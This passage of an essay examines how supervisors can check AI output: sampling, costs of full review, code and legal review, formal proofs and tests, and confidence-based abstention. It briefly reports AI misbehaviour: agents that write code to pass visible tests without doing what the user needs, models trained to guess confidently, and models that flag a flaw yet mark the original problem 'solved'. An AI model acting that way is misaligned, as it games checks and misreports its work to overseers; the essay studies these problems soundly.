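Most of these savings come from tests in which the researchers already had the correct answers and simulated collecting them one at a time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), another study of partial auditing, acknowledges that it assumes representative sampling and stable behaviour from the checking model, and that it doesn't fully model mistakes in human labels or changes in the kinds of cases being checked. The savings also concern how precisely the checks measure an average, so they don't show how many more errors a supervisor would find and fix.

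### When mistakes on hard outputs do more harm

Hard-looking outputs can be worth targeting even if errors are no more common there, because mistakes on them may do more harm. A legal opinion usually matters more than the email it is attached to. Suppose an error in one of the flat system's hard-looking outputs does ten times as much harm as an error in an easy-looking one. With the reviewer who catches half of the hard errors and 90% of the easy ones, targeted checks prevent 25 units of harm and random checks about 8. Targeting prevents more harm as long as a hard error does at least 1.44 times as much harm as an easy one. To target checks this way, the supervisor only needs to judge which outputs would do the most harm if they were wrong.

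I think this objection shows that random checks aren't always best, but it supports checking the outputs where errors would matter most, and difficulty is only a rough guide to which those are.

Supervisors who can judge how much harm an error would do should use that to choose which outputs to check, rather than how hard the outputs look. Converting a drug dose from one unit to another is easy, but a mistake can be fatal, while an error in a difficult puzzle may harm nobody.

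Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking outputs for review by

r × c × h / q

where r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could correct it, h is the harm an error would do, and q is the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong, with enough time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But the full formula selected about 102 errors that a reviewer could correct from the available evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone.

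The same ranking left more serious errors unreviewed. Weighted by severity, the share of error that remained was about 12 percentage points higher than under ranking by risk alone. The formula favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, over conclusions that didn't match the evidence, which Park and colleagues had rated three times as harmful. Their main measure counts only corrections, but a reviewer who spots a serious error and can't correct it can still withhold the answer. A supervisor who mainly wants to prevent harm should therefore be careful about giving much weight to ease of correction. Park and colleagues also assigned severity and ease of correction themselves, by type of error, so the test shows how the formula changes the queue, not how much harm it would prevent in practice.

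A reviewer can combine checking by stakes with random sampling. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), a paper on AI systems that read administrative records, considers designs in which a record's chance of human review is proportional to the money involved. Suppose the clerk's 1,000 invoices are worth $1 million in total, none is worth more than $10,000, and there is time to check about 100. The clerk can give a $5,000 invoice a 50% chance of a check and a $100 invoice a 1% chance. To estimate the total value of the invoices with wrong entries, the clerk divides the value of each such invoice found by its chance of being checked, which always gives $10,000, and adds up the results. Three wrong entries would suggest that invoices worth about $30,000 are affected. The clerk checks most of the large invoices, where a mistake would cost most, and the small ones still have some chance of a check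 in case the system has started getting them wrong.

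## What it costs to check everything

A supervisor who can't accept the errors that spot-checking misses has to check every output. Using the AI then saves time only if getting its answers, checking them and redoing the wrong ones takes less time than doing the work by hand.

Let h be the time a task takes by hand, g the time it takes to get the AI's output, v the time it takes to check that output, and p the share of outputs that someone has to redo. The worker spends g and v on every task, and h on a share p of them, so exhaustive checking pays when

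g + v + ph < h

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Getting the AI's output takes 5 minutes, checking it takes 40, and one output in ten fails the check and has to be redone by hand. The average is then 5 + 40 + 6 = 51 minutes, which saves 9 minutes a task. If checking takes 50 minutes instead of 40, the average is 61 and the worker would be faster without the AI.

### What it is worth to know where the errors are

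Now suppose the same errors all fall in one fifth of the tasks, and the worker can recognise that fifth. The other four fifths need no check, and the average time drops to 5 + 0.2 × 40 + 6 = 19 minutes, although the AI's accuracy hasn't changed.

The worker can save even more time by recognising the risky tasks beforehand and doing them by hand. The AI gets half of those tasks wrong, so using it on them takes 5 + 40 + 30 = 75 minutes, which is longer than doing them without it.

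| How the worker handles the tasks | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Does everything by hand | 60 |
| Uses the AI and checks every output | 51 |
| Uses the AI and checks only the risky fifth | 19 |
| Does the risky fifth by hand and leaves the rest to the AI, unchecked | 16 |

In this example, predictability saves much more time than accuracy does. If the AI stopped making errors but the worker didn't know and kept checking, the average time would fall only from 51 minutes to 45.

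*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured a similar effect on six kinds of document work common in financial firms. When a tool's output didn't show which answers were doubtful, a reviewer had to read all of it. When the output included sources and confidence levels, a reviewer could read 49% of it and, in 17 of 20 setups, still keep the remaining errors to 1%. This was a small test by an independent researcher, mostly on synthetic documents that were tidier than real ones.

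### When checks miss errors

The break-even condition assumes that the reviewer catches every error and never rejects a correct output. Let s be the reviewer's sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate, and c the cost, in minutes, of an error that gets through. If work done by hand is always right, using the AI pays when

g + v + [ps + (1 − p)f]h + p(1 − s)c < h

A reviewer who misses half the errors will seem faster than a perfect one, because nobody redoes the work the reviewer wrongly accepts. In the example, the average time falls from 51 minutes to 48, but 5% of the outputs are now wrong. The AI saves time overall only if each of those errors takes less than 240 minutes to fix later. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of correct outputs, the average time rises to 53.4 minutes and the limit falls to 132 minutes.

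*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this limit the break-even defect cost and calculates it for the case GPT-4 got wrong in the BCG experiment. Consultants with GPT-4 were faster but more often wrong, so it was worth using on that case only if a wrong recommendation cost less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. A client who invested in the wrong brand would presumably lose far more.

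The person who redoes the work can also get it wrong. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include this in their model, where delegated work is right with probability

a + (1 − a)sw

In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, the AI has a 65% chance of being right and the worker 75%, so the worker has to catch at least 38% of the AI's errors for delegated work to be as reliable as the worker's own. Workers decide how carefully to check by weighing their own effort and rewards, which may differ from their employer's. Huang and colleagues show that, as a result, a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at all.

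### Checking time on professional tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) has the most direct measurements of h and v for office work. On 220 tasks from a range of occupations, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work (h), and graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's version (v). The graders preferred GPT-5's version to the human one 39% of the time. If someone had to redo the rest from scratch, using GPT-5 would make the work 1.12 times as fast. Without review or rework, it would be 90 times as fast. With review and rework, using the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the comparisons, would take longer than doing the work by hand.

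The figure of 1.12 is probably too low, because work can lose a comparison and still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they called only about 29% of it bad or worse. If only that 29% needed redoing, the speed-up would be about 2.2. The times are also uncertain, because the professionals reported their own, and a grader who compares two versions may need more or less time than someone who checks one version before using it.

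GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but Lijo points out that review time limits how much any model can speed up the work. As long as a person spends 109 minutes reviewing work that takes 404 minutes to do without AI, even an instant and perfect model can't make the process more than 3.7 times as fast.

### Code reviewers

The effect on reviewers is easiest to see at software companies, because they keep detailed records of reviews. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output. Ten months later, they had nearly doubled it. They were submitting 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

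The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

An AI reviewer does not necessarily save people work. After open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more changes and 14% more comments per change, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Maintainers may also be giving each change less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research and development, the rate of comments had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early 2024 level on changes with signs of AI use, and to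 46% on other changes.

The people who do this checking are often not the ones who save time by using AI. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in Microsoft's open-source projects after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Less experienced contributors submitted more code, while the core developers reviewed 6.5% more and contributed 19% less code of their own.

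Some reviewers want contributors to take back part of the work of checking AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review. Most did not reject AI-written changes outright, but their willingness to review one depended on whether the contributor had explained it, tested it and would take responsibility for it afterwards. A contributor who does this spends more time preparing the change so that the reviewer can spend less time checking it.

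### Lawyers and judges

A lawyer who files a document with a court has to vouch for every case it cites. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any time AI saves lawyers will be matched by a greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value will often be negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). If it holds, v in the break-even condition rises by about as much as AI reduces drafting time.

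A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the argument includes no measurements of how lawyers spend their time, and that lawyers already check junior colleagues' work. If a human draft also needs a check that takes u minutes, the AI saves time when g + v + ph < h + u. In the original example, with v at 50 minutes, using the AI takes 61 minutes and the human draft takes 60. Adding a 20-minute check brings the human draft to 80 minutes, which makes the AI faster. A commenter answered that AI creates a kind of checking that ordinary research doesn't, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist.

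How much checking a legal document needs depends on how many cases it cites and how well known they are, as well as on how many of the citations are false. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive ChatGPT models on the same 92 drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were fabricated or attached to the wrong case fell from about 25% with early models to 1.2% with a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, but was 6.6% with the later GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less well-known ones, which take longer to verify.

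When a lawyer doesn't check an AI-written brief, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was still growing. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers do check these briefs, because court sanctions make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. That may well be true of many lawyers, but the filings suggest that others still don't check. Software could do part of the checking. In tests by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, GPT-5 with search tools caught 84% of planted citation errors, but its scores imply that fewer than half of its warnings were correct, so a person would still have to look into each one.

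### Colleagues who receive poor AI work

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct or redo it. In a September 2025 survey of 1,150 US desk workers by the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford, 40% had received some in the previous month. They reported spending an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each instance, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. According to Fortune (2025), just under half of it came from colleagues at the same level, 18% from subordinates, and 16% from managers.

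If the recipients' estimates are right, each sender saved about an hour and a half and the company still lost 20 minutes. But people don't accurately remember how long work took, as METR's developer trial showed, and BetterUp sells services to companies with problems like this one. The survey also covered only bad AI work, so it can't show whether companies lose time overall by using AI.

### Where checking is cheap

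When checking takes much less time than doing the work, unpredictable failure costs little. The break-even condition can also be written as a limit on the error rate:

p < 1 − (g + v)/h

If checking takes 1 minute instead of 40, the worker in the example gains from any AI that is right more than 10% of the time, and never has to guess which outputs are wrong. The worker can also run the AI again instead of redoing its failures by hand. If each attempt is independent and the check is perfect, the average time to get a correct output is

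(g + v)/(1 − p)

An AI that fails half the time then takes 12 minutes a task. With a 40-minute check it would take 90.

Formal proof comes closest to this ideal. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both a theorem and its proof in code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. A persuasive argument with a gap in it fails. An AI can therefore make thousands of bad attempts without taking up any of a mathematician's time, as long as the checker accepts one in the end. Nobody has to know beforehand which attempts will fail, which helps explain how AI could contribute to computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem while leading models still miscounted coffee mugs.

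Automated software tests work in a similar way. A developer writes a test once, and a computer then runs it on every new version of the program, often in seconds. Tests give weaker assurance than proofs because they try only certain inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. But tests are much easier to write, and an agent can run them and correct its code before a person sees it.

Some office work is also easy to check. Ahuja argues that a tool for copying fixed details out of documents is worthwhile even if a person reviews everything, because comparing a fee with the page it came from is quick. When checking an answer takes nearly as much thought as reaching it, full review can eliminate the benefit of using AI.

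### What cheap checks leave out

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but that may not be the theorem someone meant to prove. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 is defined as 0. Someone who defines profit as revenue minus costs in natural numbers could prove that no company ever makes a loss. A theorem can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other, in which case it applies to nothing. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

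The same problem arises with tests. If a developer asks for a program that sorts a list but tests only whether the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had also passed an automatic check. An agent that can see the tests may write code that passes them without doing what the user needs. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives hidden tests as an example of what a firm can pay for to reduce this risk.

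Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, count a test that a computer can run as part of doing the task. They reserve the term "verification" for checking that nobody has managed to reduce to a measurement, such as noticing a situation the tests don't cover. By this definition, automated tests can never remove the need for human checking, but they can greatly reduce it.

People can also check a result with little effort and still not understand it. A mathematician who wants to use a proof's method on another problem still has to work through the proof, even if the theorem is certain. Code review finds defects, but it also spreads knowledge of a program among the people who maintain it. If a program passes its tests and nobody reads it, the company may have no one who can repair it quickly when it fails. Catalini and colleagues add that people become expert checkers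 by doing routine work themselves, so a firm that automates this work may later have fewer people able to check it.

### Whether it pays to check less

Using AI can save time even when workers check its output. Lijo compares published experiments on time and quality, and in several of them workers with AI did better on both. In a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), for example, workers with AI took 40% less time and their grades were 18% higher. Such timings include the checking workers chose to do, but not the time later readers spent on errors the workers missed.

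Skipping the check may save more time. In the original example, leaving every output unchecked takes 5 + 0.1c minutes on average, where c is the number of minutes lost to each error. This is less than the 51 minutes needed with a perfect check whenever an error wastes under 460 minutes. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, skipping the check would be faster unless an error wasted more than about 4,060 minutes, or 68 hours.

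A firm can also check quickly instead of not at all. In Lijo's model, the chance of overlooking an error that is there falls exponentially with checking time. The worker should stop once another minute of checking costs more than it is likely to save, which happens when the share of outputs that are wrong and undetected falls to

k/(c − r)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error and r the time it takes to repair one. With k at 5 minutes, r at 10 and c at 600, the share is 0.85%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the worker should check for about 12 minutes, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, for less than one. Either way, 0.85% of the finished work is wrong. A better AI makes this worker faster but doesn't make the results more accurate until its own error rate is below 0.85%, when checking stops being worthwhile.

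This works only if the worker knows the error rate. A worker who believes an AI is wrong 1% of the time when the true figure is 10% saves about 12 minutes per task but loses about 34 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs. When it was told that 3% of the drafts contained an error, although 30% did, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, no finished brief contained a wrong figure. The reviewer's instructions stated the cost of each check and each error, so people might behave differently.

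A firm may also gain by checking less because other people bear some of the consequences of its errors. Suppose an error takes up 600 minutes in all, half of it customers' time. Without checks, the firm itself spends an average of 5 + 30 = 35 minutes, less than the 51 it would spend with full checking. Including customers' time, the average is 65 minutes, more than doing the work by hand.

Catalini and colleagues expect unchecked AI work to become common. In their model, computing power makes tasks ever cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying them depends on experts' wages and on how long mistakes take to show. A compiler reports some programming errors in milliseconds, but it may take years to learn that an investment was bad. When AI is cheap and verification is unaffordable, firms have a reason to use the AI unchecked and leave others with part of the risk. The paper is theoretical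 and doesn't measure how much unchecked work firms use.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* reaches a less one-sided conclusion from another economic model. Firms do not necessarily buy too little verification, and if their failures carry no shared risk, a small coordinated cut in verification could even leave society better off. But spending a little less on additional AI capacity and a little more on verification would be an improvement, because AI agents would waste less of the remaining capacity.

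At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly as human review declined, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But AI reviewers had replaced part of the human review, and records of reversed changes would miss defects that nobody had found yet.

In Lijo's example, a firm could stop checking only after 352 consecutive drafts of the same kind without an error, which would make it 95% confident that the AI's error rate was below 0.85%.

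## Letting the system say when it is unsure

A supervisor who can't foresee a system's errors could ask the system to flag them. The system has information the supervisor lacks, such as how close it came to giving a different answer. If its confidence were reliably low on its wrong outputs, people could review those outputs and leave the rest alone.

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence scores than correct ones.

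Suppose the invoice system with scattered errors, which gets 100 of 1,000 invoices wrong, abstains on the 200 where its confidence is lowest. If those 200 include 80 of the errors, coverage is 80% and the risk falls from 10% to 2.5%, because 20 of the other 800 entries are wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 200 will include about 20 of them and the risk will stay at about 10%. The clerk then has to enter 200 invoices by hand, with no improvement in the reliability of the other entries.

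### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the system's answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

Answering raises the system's score on average only when its chance of being right, q, is greater than the threshold t. If t is 0.9, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. An answer with a 95% chance of being right then earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, while one with an 80% chance loses 1 point on average.

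A supervisor can also start from the costs. If a wrong answer does λ times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), so an error that does 19 times as much harm calls for 95% confidence. In practice abstaining isn't free either, because somebody has to do the task instead. If each abstention costs k points, answering pays when

q > (λ − k)/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of 9 and an abstention cost of 1, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%.

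The threshold is the lowest confidence at which the system will answer, so its overall accuracy should be higher than the threshold. If its answers' chances of being right are spread evenly between 90% and 100%, 95% of them will be right. A supervisor who only needs 90% of the answers to be right can therefore set the threshold below 90%. This assumes that the system's confidence matches its chance of being right.

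### Calibration and discrimination

Well-calibrated confidence scores match the share of right answers on average, but they can still give no help in finding errors. A common way to measure calibration is to sort answers into bands by confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |average confidence − share correct|

where n is the number of answers in a band and N is the total. This doesn't measure discrimination, which depends on whether right answers rank above wrong ones.

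The invoice system gets 90% of its entries right. If it reports 90% confidence on every invoice, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because right and wrong entries have the same score. A threshold of 85% lets every entry through, and one of 95% blocks them all.

Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. Suppose the system reports 99% confidence on every right entry and 98% on every wrong one. It is badly overconfident about its errors, but a clerk who checked a sample would soon discover that anything below 99% was wrong. Rescaling the scores can correct the calibration, but it can't improve discrimination if it leaves the answers in the same order.

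Something like the first case occurs in current models. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models that read images to predict their accuracy on different visual tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% on average and achieved 87%. But it predicted its lowest accuracy on searching for details in high-resolution images, where it scored 94%, one of its best results. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar split in AI agents, whose calibration improved over two years while their discrimination on web research did not.

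### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model to give its confidence as a number. This works with any chatbot, but the numbers can be coarse. One model trained to report its confidence used only multiples of 0.1, so raising the confidence threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 would have changed nothing.

A second method uses the model's own probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of "true". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both techniques and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5,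 Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Not every provider gives customers access to these probabilities.

Researchers can also ask the same question several times, or in several wordings, and measure how often the answers agree. This requires no special access, but each answer takes several times as much computation. Finally, they can train a probe on the model's activations, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did, which requires access to the model's internals.

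A model's internal signals may contain information that its words don't express. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Kim and Moon found something similar with token probabilities. They measured how well different scores correlated with a model's unusual weakness on particular tasks compared with other models. The average correlation was 0.12 for predictions made beforehand, 0.13 for confidence stated right after answering, and 0.26 for the probabilities the model assigned to its answers on just five questions of each kind. This last signal is still weak, but it came from questions nobody had marked.

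Models' predictions of their own accuracy, made before they attempted the tasks, were close to useless for deciding which visual tasks to give them. The 26 open models that Kim and Moon analysed predicted 84% accuracy on average and reached 72%. Their predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time. Training three models on their own past results corrected most of their overconfidence, but they still couldn't reliably predict which unfamiliar tasks would be harder for them. A supervisor would do better to look up how other models performed on the same kind of task. This matters because visual perception accounted for most of the errors in Humanity's First Exam.

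### What a low score means

A model's uncertainty can indicate that a problem is hard even when its answer is correct. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared several confidence signals with the share of other models that failed each problem. They asked mathematics questions in seven equivalent forms, such as a dialogue or a Chinese translation. Disagreement between a model's answers correlated with the other models' failure rate at 0.53 to 0.56, and still at about 0.49 for problems the model had originally answered correctly.

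In one example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered an algebra question correctly. On seven rewordings of the question, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times, and no usable answer twice. A supervisor who treated disagreement among the answers as a warning would have sent a correct answer for review. The review would have found no error, though it would still have been useful if the same kind of question was going to come up again in different words.

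This link to difficulty is a drawback if the supervisor is mainly concerned about failures on easy tasks. Problems that other models failed also tended to be ones people found hard, though the link was weaker. A warning that mostly follows difficulty will therefore go off on many outputs a person would have checked anyway, and may not go off when a model miscounts coffee mugs. Bao and colleagues didn't test this directly.

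A more basic weakness of agreement is that a model can make the same mistake every time. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in the written reasoning of models from five families. They measured uncertainty from token probabilities over the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on, and tested how well each measurement predicted a wrong final answer.

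In 14 of 23 combinations of model and test, some early stretch of the text predicted failure better than the whole text. Thoria and colleagues interpret this as committed failure, where the model settles on a wrong approach early and the rest adds only noise. In the other nine, which they call persistent uncertainty, the whole text generally predicted failure best. The early stretch's advantage was small, averaging 0.013 on a scale that runs up to 1, so the result is more useful for understanding how errors develop than for catching them.

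One study compared signals of uncertainty in a single answer with agreement among 15 answers, using three models on graduate-level science questions. It scored them by PR-AUC, which is higher when a signal catches failures without raising many false alarms. Chance level on PR-AUC equals the failure rate, whereas on AUROC it is always 0.5. Agreement scored about 0.78, and uncertainty in a single answer about 0.42. Combining the two added 0.03 to 0.05, but for any one model that gain could be due to chance. Agreement is therefore the better signal when generating 15 answers is practical.

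The method also needs models that fail fairly often. Thoria and colleagues excluded one combination because the model got only 1.1% of the problems wrong, which left too few failures to study. Supervisors of reliable systems also have few failures to work with.

### Why models guess

Models sometimes fail to warn that they are unsure because developers have rewarded them for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with even a 1% chance of being right should guess. On such a test, a model that admits uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

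Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank admitting ignorance below a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are therefore likely to produce models that guess confidently. Zhou and colleagues offered a related explanation for why wrong answers replaced refusals as GPT models developed.

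Kalai and colleagues trace a model's wrong guesses to the first stage of training, when it learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say that it doesn't know. But when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

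"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that existing tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because each mistake loses 9 points. This would remove the reward for wild guesses. It wouldn't by itself make the model's confidence estimates accurate, and the paper doesn't test whether developers who used such scoring would get more reliable models.

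### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models of early 2025 were less likely to recognise that a question had no answer when they worked through it at length. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some rested on false assumptions, and others left out essential facts. For example, nobody can work out how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight.

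The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declined to give a definite answer. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average and did worse even on mathematics and science, where they had received the most training. When the researchers let one of them, s1, reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often, and sometimes less.

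The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer. A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when to abstain helped considerably, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. These results come from only two pairs of models, and another language model decided what counted as abstaining. It agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. The test also concerns faulty questions, and a model that is good at spotting those could still fail to recognise its own mistakes on sound questions.

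Newer models are much better at rejecting faulty questions, though the improvement is uneven. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other was impossible because of a single changed value or assumption. Models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions didn't mention that any might be flawed. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3.

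Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together missed 12 of 90. All 12 replies described the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then solved a corrected version of the problem and marked the original "solved". In one problem, the loads on a beam would lift its left end 3.49 mm off the ground, but the gauge showed that the end had moved 2.84 mm down. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge and gave the solution for the lifted beam.

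An engineer who read that reply would get both the warning and a useful answer, while software that read only the word "solved" would miss both. Eight of the 12 misses came from the same type of beam problem, where disregarding one bad reading is a sensible repair, so the total of 12 overstates how often these models hide a serious problem. The misses still show that a supervisor has to decide where a warning should appear and make sure that a person or program checks there.

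The wording of the form also mattered. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems instead of 12, and Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 instead of 9. But Opus 4.8 then solved 19 of the valid problems instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29.

Measuring this ability only once can mislead. Opus 5 made those 12 rejections in one run, but in three earlier runs with the same instructions it had rejected 23, 26 and 29. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its results varied more than they had seen in three runs.

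### Training a model to follow a threshold

If models learned to guess because of how they were tested and trained, different rewards might teach them to abstain when unsure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains models on the scoring rule derived above. The user sets a target accuracy, such as 90%, and the model decides which questions to answer so that at least that share of its answers is right.

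In an earlier, failed attempt, the model behaved the same way whatever the target. He and his colleagues trace this to a step in the usual training method, which samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward, and divides by how much the rewards vary. When a group contains only right and wrong answers, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so losing 9 points has the same effect as losing 1. They removed the division. They also scaled down all the rewards for high targets as training went on, because very large penalties made training unstable. Multiplying every reward for a target by the same positive number doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I'm unsure".

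As the accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a small version of Qwen3 declined to answer rose from 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. The share of its answers that were right rose from 68% to 81%, still 9 points short of the 90% target.

The average combines very different results across subjects. A bigger Qwen3 model met its targets almost perfectly on three mathematics tests. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same shortfall as a version without the abstention training. Its scores imply that the training made it decline more of these questions but hardly improved the reliability of the answers it still gave, so it was not much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

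A separate program could instead decide whether the system should answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that a trained answer selector answered more trivia questions than a threshold on calibrated confidence did, and got a smaller share of them wrong. With either method, someone has to handle the cases the system declines.

### Whether people act on the warning

A warning is useful only if people understand it and can act on it. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, well below that of the model's internal confidence, which they did not see.

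The explanations lost most of the information in the model's probabilities. Longer explanations also misled participants by making them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Participants did respond to plain statements of doubt, giving lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure". The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that reports its uncertainty accurately. In those cases, participants' judgements of the answers were better calibrated and distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones more reliably.

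However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most had no specialist knowledge, and when they overruled the model, their answers were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A warning marked an answer as doubtful but didn't supply the right one. In an office, the person who receives the warning needs to know enough to correct the answer or be able to pass the case to someone who does. The models in this study are now old, but this limit on how much a warning can help has little to do with the model.

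People may also stop responding to warnings if most are false. The share of errors caught is the share the system flags, multiplied by the share of those flags that people check, multiplied by the share of errors they recognise when they check. If a system flags 90% of its errors, a clerk checks 80% of those flags, and the clerk recognises 90% of the errors they check, the office catches about 65% of the errors.

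### How good the scores would have to be

Confidence scores can replace human foresight only if they are good enough for the task. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 invoices are wrong and the clerk wants to leave no more than 10 errors. The clerk starts with the lowest-confidence entries and has to keep reading until they have found 90 errors. The table shows how many entries that takes if the clerk recognises every error and the scores of right and wrong entries form two bell curves of equal width.

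| AUROC | Entries to read |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 900 |
| 0.75 | about 660 |
| 0.85 | about 470 |
| 0.90 | about 360 |
| 0.95 | about 220 |
| 0.99 | about 110 |

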